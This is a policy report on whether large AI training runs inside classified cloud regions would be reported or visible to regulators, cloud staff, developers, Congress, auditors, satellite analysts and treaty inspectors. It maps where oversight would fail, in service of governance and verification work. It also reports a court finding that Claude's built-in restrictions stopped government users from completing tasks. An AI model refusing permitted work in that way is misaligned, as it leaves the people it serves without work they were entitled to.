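California's SB 53 avoids most conflicts with federal secrecy rules. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, or where federal law overrides it. Classified contracts require the company to follow federal secrecy rules, so a state duty to disclose classified facts would not apply. Developers may also cut material from published documents to protect national security.

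Congress may remove these duties anyway. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's ban has no end date. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the incident and risk reports that companies send to Commerce, and the bill does not exclude reports about secret projects.

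### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to report a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the provider learns that it will, which can happen before training ends.

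Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems" supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does not mention models. The act treats a model as the trained component and a system as the product built around it, such as a chatbot with an interface. The same article's exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models", so a strict reader could conclude that the legislators left military models subject to the notification duty.

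That reading would probably have little effect. Under the same paragraph, the act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work, so a company training a model for French intelligence could rely on that provision instead. The EU's founding treaties also let a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The more realistic difficulty arises when a company sells a model to the public and also supplies it to a defence ministry, because the defence contract does not release the company from the duties that come with the public sale.

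The EU AI Act would normally not cover an American agency's model. Its duties on general-purpose models apply to providers that place such models on the EU market, and a model that stays in an American Top Secret region is not placed on that market.

### A contractor in a Top Secret region

Suppose an AI company with revenue above $5 billion agrees to train a model for an intelligence agency, using 2 × 10^26 operations on machines in Amazon's Top Secret cloud. Only the agency will own and use the model. The company is American, so the rules about foreign customers don't apply.

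Whether the company could report the run depends first on what the agency has classified. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. A training run under an agency contract meets that condition. The contract includes a specification that lists which facts are classified. If the agency classified the training data but not the size of the run, the company could report the size as it would any other business fact.

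If the size or existence of the run is classified, whoever receives the report needs a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know. Commerce employs people with clearances, so it can meet those conditions. A more restrictive rule, in the federal manual for cleared contractors, forbids a company to pass classified information from one agency's contract to another agency without permission from the agency that controls its classification. The customer agency can therefore block its contractor's report.

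| Instrument and its status | Who would report | To whom | Whether secrecy rules would allow a classified report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | The AI company; Amazon, if the cluster was large enough | Commerce | Yes, with the agency's permission |
| September 2024 proposal (never final) | The same | Commerce | Only with permission and a secure route in place of email |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The AI company, on delivery; its outside assessor, at least every six months | Commerce; some reports also to state attorneys general | With permission for Commerce; no for the states |
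| Great American AI Act (draft) | The AI company and its auditors | Mainly Commerce's AI testing centre | With permission |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | The AI company, if the sale counts as commerce | National Security Agency; a federal register | With permission for the agency; no for a public register |
| Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | The AI company, if it chooses | National Security Agency and other agencies | With permission |
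| White House accord (in force, voluntary) | Internal teams and the outside auditor, if the company signed | The company's own board committee | Only if everyone involved is cleared |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act (in force; from January 2027) | The AI company, on deployment, incidents and internal risks | State offices and the public | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Nobody, as the model is not on the EU market | European Commission | Does not arise |

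The FRONTIER Act would create the sharpest conflict because it has heavy penalties for not reporting and no rule for classified material. The company would have to give Commerce a full model report when it delivered the model, and could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for withholding it. If the agency refused permission to send the report, sending it would breach the contract and could be a crime.

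An act of Congress normally prevails over an executive order, but that may not settle the matter in Commerce's favour. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court traced the president's control over national security information to the Constitution and observed that courts are reluctant to interfere unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. A bill that mentions classified material only in connection with notices to Congress is weak evidence that Congress meant to override an agency's secrecy decision. Commerce's position would be much stronger if Congress added a sentence requiring agencies to permit these reports.

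The outside assessor would also have trouble inspecting classified work. The bill gives the assessor access to a very large developer's unredacted records, and lets the developer impose security measures to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The yearly audit provisions also allow such measures for national security, but the section on assessors does not list that ground. An assessor without clearances would still have to stay out of the classified region. Its report would have to describe that restriction, so Commerce would at least learn that part of the company's work was closed to inspection.

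A state attorney general who had opted in could sue the company for not filing the model report, and the company might be unable to explain why without revealing the contract. The bill gives the US attorney general the right to intervene in such a case. The same official would be responsible for collecting the federal penalty and for prosecuting anyone who disclosed the secret, so the Justice Department or the White House would be more likely than a court to settle a dispute between Commerce and an intelligence agency.

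## Who inside the classified environment could see a training run

Some people inside the classified environment would know about a large training run from the start, whatever the company reports to Commerce, because the run would occupy a data centre for weeks and cost well over $100 million. Most of them would see only part of it, such as its electricity use or the invoice, and few have any regular reason to tell an overseer.

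Suppose an intelligence agency takes a finished model from an AI developer and, in a Top Secret region, trains it much further by reinforcement learning in a secret simulation of computer networks. The run uses 25,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, a quarter of Amazon's planned 100,000. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it reaches 10^26 FLOP in 51 days, or about 31 million chip-hours. No agency is known to have done anything like this.

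### The provider's cleared staff

The provider's capacity planners would probably be the first to learn of a training run. AWS tells customers they can start "hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes", but this works only if that many servers are idle. An agency that wanted every AI chip in a region would therefore have to reserve them well ahead, and the planners would have to decide what to do with other customers' work. Other agencies might also notice when their own requests for chips failed.

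Metering would give the provider a figure. AWS sells its Top Secret cloud as a variable cost that rises with use, so it has to count the use, although its public description of the service does not mention who reads the records. Anyone with the chip-hours could work out a ceiling for the run:

31 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP a second ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The true total is 40 per cent of that ceiling. To estimate it more closely, an employee would need to know how heavily the run used the chips, from utilisation counters, temperatures or power draw.

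Technicians in the building would know a lot about the cluster's power use. A cluster of this size would draw about 50 megawatts, and its demand would change sharply whenever thousands of chips paused or restarted together. Technicians would also make frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. At the same rate, the agency's run would have about 600. A cleared technician who replaced failed boards in the same cluster every day for seven weeks would almost certainly notice that one customer was using all of it.

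None of these employees would need to read the agency's data, and most could not. Amazon designs its current servers so that its own operators cannot log in to a customer's machine, and the classified regions presumably use the same design. Network engineers would see the volume and timing of traffic among the chips but not its content, so they would not know whether the model was learning to break into networks or to label satellite images.

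In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time on inference, running the model to produce attempts at a task, and the rest adjusting the model according to the scores. This pattern is less regular than the one Heim and colleagues proposed looking for, so a provider that relied on their pattern could even mistake the agency's training run for a heavily used chatbot.

Under the cloud provider's contract, its staff may access information about a training run and use it to operate the service. They would routinely learn of the run through metering and repairs, but neither task involves reporting it to a regulator. An employee who told an uncleared colleague about the run could lose their clearance and face prosecution if the details were classified.

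### Uncleared staff at headquarters

Employees without clearances at the provider's headquarters would see only ordinary business records related to the run. Purchasing staff would know that the company had bought chips for government work, and an energy team would have arranged the electricity. These employees would know about the capacity long before the agency used it, but they could not tell from the records what the agency did with it.

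The accounts would show even less. A run costing about $140 million, the earlier estimate for the same amount of computing on H100s, would equal less than half a per cent of AWS's $33 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. An uncleared accountant would probably see that amount only as part of a total for government business.

The air gap matters most for safety and compliance teams. A provider can detect large training runs in its commercial cloud by automatically collecting usage records from every commercial region. Records from a classified region do not leave automatically. The provider can send software updates in, but someone must check anything that comes out for classified content. A compliance officer without a clearance would therefore receive no alert about a training run there.

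The provider could get security clearances for a few compliance officers. The customer agency would still have to accept that they had a need to know, and they could not explain what they found to uncleared superiors. The company's facility security officer, who manages its clearances, would know which employees worked on the contract but would have no reason to ask how many chips a job used.

### What the model's developer would learn

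AI developers normally use software to check customers' requests to their models for signs of misuse, and staff can suspend an account. Both depend on a connection between the customer and the developer, which an air gap removes.

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists undisputed facts about Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security users. After Anthropic hands the model over to the department or a main contractor, the company cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic's limits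 on military use exist only in its contracts.

Palantir and AWS ran the software platform and cloud services that hosted Anthropic's AI, according to Fortune (2026), so their cleared staff may have known more about its daily use than Anthropic did. The department and the cloud companies also test each new Claude model before approving it. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

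A developer in Anthropic's position would not detect the agency's training run. Even if it could read the risk scores, those scores would cover prompts to the model it delivered, and the agency would be training a separate copy.

But the agency would first have to get that copy. Developers of closed models usually let customers use the weights but not take a copy, so the agency would need a licence to train the model or a training service that the developer had approved. The developer would then learn about the plan during contract talks, but probably not how large the run would be. An agency that started from an open model, such as those NVIDIA publishes, could bring the files into the region without asking anyone.

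OpenAI has negotiated a closer view of its own models. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only service in which the company runs its own safety software and updates the classifiers that look for misuse. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the department, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this lets it verify for itself that the department respects the agreed limits, such as those on domestic surveillance.

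The published terms cover the use of OpenAI's models and would not let the company see a model that an agency trained separately on rented chips. They also exclude the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement. Vincent reported that suppliers and deployment methods differ from one military system to another, so neither company's case establishes what other developers can see.

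A developer would learn the most about a training run if its own employees carried it out. Under the Defense Department's plan to let AI companies train models on classified data, cleared company engineers might set up the run and would then know its exact size. Safety researchers at the company's unclassified offices would know only what their cleared colleagues could lawfully tell them.

News can also reach a developer informally, but acting on it carries risk. An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with one of the department's software suppliers. Under Secretary Emil Michael then cited the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a national security threat. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company had no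 objection. Employees who heard a rumour of a secret training run would have reason to hesitate before asking about it.

### The supply-chain ruling

The department called Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The California court held in August 2026 that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the department had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. By then, the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

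The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

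The majority accepted that a vendor's influence over its own model can be a security risk. The influence it described comes from training before delivery and from the contract, so disconnecting the vendor from the model does not remove the risk.

According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the company's motive did not matter. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, favours the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who would have confined the law to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the department found unreasonable would now count as a risk.

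The case gives developers a reason to be careful about asking for monitoring, although monitoring was not at issue. The 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk includes the chance that someone may "extract data" in order to "surveil" the use of a product. Secretly collecting usage records from a classified region would fit those words more easily than Anthropic's conduct did. An agreed feed of records should be safe, and OpenAI's terms suggest that the department will accept some monitoring. A developer that insisted on a feed over the department's objection would be in a weaker position, because the majority found that the department could exclude Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

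The rule against companies disabling military AI systems in President Trump's June 2026 memorandum also restricts monitoring less than intervention. A developer could comply and still count chip-hours, if the agency allowed it.

The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

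### Officials who approve and pay for the run

Inside the agency, the programme office would know nearly everything about the training run, including the model's purpose, the training data, the amount of computing and the test results. It would also control most of what anyone else learned. Contract staff would check the provider's invoices. If the agency ordered the machines through Commercial Cloud Enterprise, which the CIA awarded for all the intelligence agencies, CIA contract staff could also see the order's value.

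The authorising official would see different papers, which describe the system's design and connections, the sensitivity of its data and any known security weaknesses. Intelligence Community Directive 503 concerns risks to information, so the official could approve the system without learning how many FLOP the agency planned to use or what the finished model might be able to do. If the agency trained the model on an already approved system, the official might not have to make a new decision unless the agency changed the system significantly.

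The intelligence community's chief information officer, who works under the director of national intelligence, has legal authority (50 U.S.C. § 3032) to approve information technology purchases that affect the overall design of the agencies' systems. An order for 25,000 AI chips would surely qualify. But if an agency already had a large standing order for cloud services, it could charge the training run to that order like any other job, and the chief information officer would have no new purchase to approve.

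Agency heads must also keep a list of their major information systems, including national security systems, under 44 U.S.C. § 3505. The list might include the cluster, but it would not record each job run there.

White House staff would hear about demand for computing in advance. In the White House's June memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), President Trump told his science adviser and budget director to work with the defence and intelligence chiefs to draw up the plan for giving agencies enough advanced computing. An agency that wanted a cluster of this size would have to make its case to them to get a place in the plan.

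The same memorandum orders agencies to share models they develop themselves where possible, and to start joint exchanges of data and models by 3 October 2026. Officials at other agencies might find the model on such an exchange after its training had ended. The developing agency could presumably withhold an especially sensitive model.

### AI inventories and the 2024 memorandum

Since 2020, a presidential order has required most federal agencies to keep inventories of how they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget's current guidance, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, requires them to publish these inventories every year. The memorandum exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory, and it does not cover AI in national security systems at any agency. So the Energy Department publishes an inventory but can leave out a model it runs in its Secret cloud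 for nuclear weapons work.

The Defense Department's first inventory of its own AI projects had a similar gap, because it left out classified ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that the inventory contained 685 projects.

For about 19 months, agencies had to compile something closer to a classified register. President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October 2024. Its accompanying framework required agencies to send the national security adviser an annual list of their high-impact uses of AI in national security systems. Agencies also had to appoint chief AI officers, who would have been obvious people to ask about a large training run.

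Even that register might not have included the run while it was under way, because agencies had to list high-impact uses and a model still in training does not yet have a use. The agency might have listed the model only when it was ready to deploy it, and perhaps not even then if the use did not count as high-impact.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. He ordered the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for classified systems, to issue a governance policy in its place by 3 September. The policy is supposed to follow the civilian guidance as far as appropriate. If officials copy the civilian inventories, they will again record uses of AI but not training. The White House did not require them to publish the policy.

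### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse inside an agency and reports to its head and to Congress. The inspector general of the intelligence community has a right to any records about programmes under the director of national intelligence, and may question contractors' employees as well as officials. In principle, the inspector general could obtain the provider's metering records and question the technicians who replaced the boards.

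An agency head can stop an inspector general's inquiry in some cases. The director of national intelligence may do so to protect vital national security interests and must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The CIA director has the same power over the CIA's inspector general. The defence secretary can block inquiries into intelligence matters and some other sensitive subjects, and the department's inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days. Blocking an inquiry into a training run would therefore draw the committees' attention to it.

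Oversight by an inspector general is weak here because the inspector general must first have a reason to look. Auditors review each agency's information security every year, but they examine a sample of systems and ask about things like passwords and missing software updates. An audit of cloud spending might find a bill for 31 million chip-hours. Auditors would then want to know whether the agency had paid a fair price, and they could ask what it had bought.

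A complaint is the other likely trigger. Intelligence employees and contractors, including the provider's cleared staff, can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. But the law defines an urgent concern as a serious problem, a breach of the law, a false statement to Congress or retaliation against someone who reported one of these. A technician who had only seen a very large training run would struggle to show that it met this definition.

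The independence of inspectors general is also in doubt. President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Their successors know that he could fire them for an inquiry the White House dislikes.

### Congress

The two congressional intelligence committees have a broader legal right to information than any other outside body. 50 U.S.C. § 3091 requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Section 3092 puts a similar duty on agency heads and requires them to provide any information the committees request. It also lets agency heads consider the need to protect sensitive sources and methods, and agencies sometimes use this provision to limit who receives the details.

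The law does not define "significant", so the agency would make the first judgement. It could reasonably decide that a $140 million project to build a tool for hacking into networks had to be reported to the committees. It could also treat the run as routine technical work that supports intelligence activities. A committee member who asked about the largest model the agency had ever trained would be entitled to an answer, but members might not think to ask.

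Spending rules are the more dependable way for the congressional committees to learn of a training run. Agencies may spend only what Congress has specifically authorised for intelligence, and they must notify the committees when they move funds to a different, more urgent activity. An agency would therefore have to notify them if it paid for the run with money budgeted for a satellite, but not if its cloud services budget was large enough to cover it.

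The figures are in a secret schedule attached to each year's intelligence authorisation act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), from the House Intelligence Committee, provides for the schedule to go to the appropriations committees of both chambers and to the president, who passes the relevant parts to the agencies. The committees also receive detailed budget books to justify the amounts. But US intelligence spending exceeds $100 billion a year, and the run would make up little more than 0.1 per cent of it. A separate law requires an independent cost estimate for major intelligence systems that cost more than $500 million in 2010 prices. The run alone would cost far less than that, but a programme that also built the data centre might exceed the threshold.

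The committees have begun to add AI provisions to these bills. The House version for 2026 had a section on making agencies' policies consistent when they use classified data to train or refine models, and another on measuring how agencies adopt technology. Both concern general practice, so a committee would not learn from either that a particular run had started. A third section concerned guidance on the "novel and significant expenditures" that the CIA must report to Congress. If that guidance treated a very large training run as novel, the CIA would have to report what it spent on one. The National Security Agency would not have to, because the duty comes from the law on the CIA.

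Congress passed the final version of the intelligence act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The defence act also requires the Defense Department to develop a common way of assessing the AI models it uses and to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI. Both provisions could lead officials to ask about models trained in classified regions, but neither sets a threshold in FLOP.

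The armed services committees would be involved if the agency belonged to the Defense Department, as the National Security Agency does. If the department put the run inside a special access programme, 10 U.S.C. § 119 would require it to notify the armed services and appropriations committees at least 30 days before starting the programme, and to send them a yearly report on the programme's milestones and costs. These requirements cover programmes rather than individual training runs, so a run could be a single line in the report on a much larger programme. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can also withhold details from the regular report and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

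### The Government Accountability Office

GAO has wide legal power to examine how agencies spend public money. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. For decades, the CIA has largely refused to let GAO audit it.

A 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence tells other agencies to cooperate with GAO in general, but makes an exception for core intelligence work such as collection, analysis and intelligence funding, where the intelligence committees have the main responsibility for oversight. A model trained to break into foreign networks would probably fall under that exception. GAO has a better chance of seeing a training run in an ordinary military programme, since its cleared staff regularly review secret weapons projects. But it normally starts such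 reviews at the request of Congress, so someone there would first have to know enough to ask for one.

### Who would see what

The table shows the hypothetical run from the position of each of these people. It leaves out outsiders such as foreign inspectors, who would have to rely on signs visible from outside the facility.

| Who | What they could see | Legal right to know | What would routinely bring up the run |
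|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cleared staff | Chips, hours, power, repairs and network load, without data or purpose | As far as the contract allows | Reservations, metering and repairs |
| Provider's uncleared headquarters staff | Chip purchases, electricity and combined revenue | None | Nothing |
| Developer of the original model | The plan to train it, and the details if its cleared engineers take part | As far as the contract allows | A request for a licence, if the model is closed |
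| Agency's programme office | Nearly everything | Full | Its own work on the project |
| Authorising official | System design, connections and sensitivity of the data | Full for the system's security | Approval of a new or much-changed system |
| Intelligence community's chief information officer | Large technology purchases | Approval of many purchases | A new order, but not a job under an existing one |
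| White House staff | Agencies' demand for computing | Whatever the president orders | The computing plan, and perhaps the new AI policy |
| Inspectors general | Nearly anything they ask for, unless an agency head blocks it | Broad | Nothing, though an audit or complaint might |
| Intelligence committees | Budgets, notified activities and answers to questions | Broad | The yearly budget, or a notice if the agency judges the run significant or moves money to pay for it |
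| Armed services committees | Costs and milestones of special access programmes | Broad for defence work | The yearly report, if the run is in such a programme |
| Government Accountability Office | Some military programmes, little intelligence work | Broad on paper, hard to enforce for intelligence | Nothing, unless Congress asks for a review |

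## What outsiders and treaty inspectors could detect

People without a security clearance can find many very large data centres and estimate how much power they use. They cannot tell from outside whether the machines are training a model, which agency is paying, or what the finished model can do. An estimate of size may be enough for a journalist investigating one building, but a government that had agreed to limit training runs would want evidence about the runs themselves, including those at its rivals' most secret sites.

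### Permits, satellite images and chip sales

Many American data centres appear in local records before anyone photographs them. Companies usually need building, water and air-quality permits, and local governments put many of these documents online. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of AI data centres, describes in its *Methodology* how it uses them. Air permits are especially useful because backup diesel generators pollute, so the company must state how many it will install and how powerful they are. These figures give a first estimate of the site's power demand, though it can be too low because the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup power than they need to run. Applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

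Outsiders can also use satellite images to find data centres. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers look for cooling units with fans, rows of generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack.

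Satellite imagery works best when the observer already knows roughly where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown sites or following their daily operation. In April 2025, for example, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Anyone who knew the location of Amazon's planned government data centres could check the company's progress this way.

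Outsiders can also trace chips through sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and ownership data is even less helpful for a classified region, because a count by owner does not separate the chips Amazon installs there from those in its commercial cloud.

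Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The missing capacity is not necessarily secret, because the researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of their entries are in the United States. They also study other countries, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in China.

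### Estimating a site's size

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so cooling equipment indicates how much computing a building can support. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units in an image, measure their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. They then calculate

power for computers = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

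The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its figures for computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, its method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

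Amazon's buildings are especially hard to assess. The standard AWS design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. Analysts have to rely on permits, substations and company statements instead.

The hypothetical run described earlier, on 25,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, would draw about 50 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable from 10 megawatts, based on Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centres in images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

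If an analyst's estimate for such a site were off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 70 megawatts. With the same type of chip, the site would need a minimum of 36 to 71 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is precise enough to establish that a run of this size is possible.

Power demand is a weaker clue without images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw far more than that. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw steady power day and night. A utility would notice a new customer of this size but could not tell from the load alone that it was running AI.

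### Seeing a site and seeing a run

A thermal image from a drone can show that a data centre is working, but not whether it is training a model or answering analysts' questions, because chips give off heat doing either. Even at commercial sites, outsiders often do not know who uses the machines. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site's computing capacity as equal to 199,000 H100s and names Google as the chips' owner, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

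The customer is even harder to identify in a classified region. Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts covers unclassified GovCloud regions as well as classified ones, and the buildings may look alike. Fences, guards and job advertisements for technicians with Top Secret clearances could suggest that a site does classified work, but they would not show whether the customer was the CIA, the Air Force or a contractor.

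Outsiders can learn a data centre's size and power supply and still know little about what it will hold. When the National Security Agency was building its data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, in the early 2010s, journalists knew its location, its cost of roughly $1.5 billion and its power supply of 65 megawatts, which would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP on today's chips. But published estimates of how much data it would store ranged from a few exabytes to a yottabyte, a difference of more than a hundred thousandfold.

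Foreign intelligence services have better satellite imagery than researchers can buy, and they can also intercept communications. These services are most likely to learn about a particular run from a person. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to learn of secret AI projects. Such evidence can reveal a run's purpose, which photographs cannot, but a government that relies on a spy usually cannot show its evidence to other treaty members.

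The model's abilities are hardest to establish from outside, because even the exact number of operations would be only a rough guide to them.

### Military sites in proposed AI treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains one of the most detailed draft treaties. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. Governments would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility and register the facility's location and the chips' type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Inspectors would then monitor how the chips were used.

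At such a low limit, one unmonitored classified region would matter a great deal. The 25,000 chips in the imagined run, at 40 per cent of peak speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 ÷ (25,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 44,000 seconds,

or about 12 hours. The draft gives a government 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site, so occasional visits could not enforce the limit. That is why Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring.

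The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers military and intelligence sites, but allows sensitive facilities to have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that other countries may see special treatment as unfair. But they insist that someone must still check these data centres for dangerous AI work, and they leave the details to the treaty's technical body.

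The rules for inspecting suspicious sites contain a larger exception. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own classified regions, while a country without a seat on the council could not.

Other proposals try to protect secrets by inspecting hardware but not data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to the largest clusters. Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check that nobody had tampered with the remote monitoring. Scher and Thiergart expect inspections of data centres that run classified government networks to be politically difficult. They would monitor the AI chips instead and keep AI data centres apart from sensitive military installations.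 This would help where a classified region holds mostly databases and email, because inspectors could stay out of those halls, but not much where the AI work itself is secret.

A third approach would keep inspectors at the edge of the site. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Soviet and American inspectors stood outside former missile factories in each other's countries and could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, large vehicles as they left. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes something similar for data. Equipment on the line between a data centre and the outside world would record a hash of all traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal its contents. The operator would declare what the machines had been doing and, on request, show that this work matched the hashes. An intelligence agency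 would still have to describe the work to someone, and the description might be classified.

None of these systems is ready for a secret site. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a design that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing their data, but presents it as a working draft and asks engineers to find its faults. Scher and colleagues think that in-chip monitoring devices secure enough to withstand a capable government are two to five years away.

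Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposed agreement mainly about military computing. A system would track how much computing each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors now monitor nuclear material. Governments would first have to agree on which computing counts as military. A Top Secret region where analysts summarise reports and engineers train models for weapons would be hard to classify.

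### How managed access works in arms control

Arms control treaties usually reconcile inspection with secrecy through managed access, in which inspectors enter a site but the host may shield agreed kinds of secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, including at a military base. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, so no single country has a veto like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

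The host and the inspectors then negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. It may let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random, or admit only one inspector to an especially sensitive room. If it refuses full access somewhere, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way. The inspectors can also interview staff, a right that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites as a precedent for AI.

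By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed through routine inspections that every stockpile declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had been destroyed. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is uncertain how one would work at a secret base if the host did not want to cooperate. The 1998 US law that put the convention into effect also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

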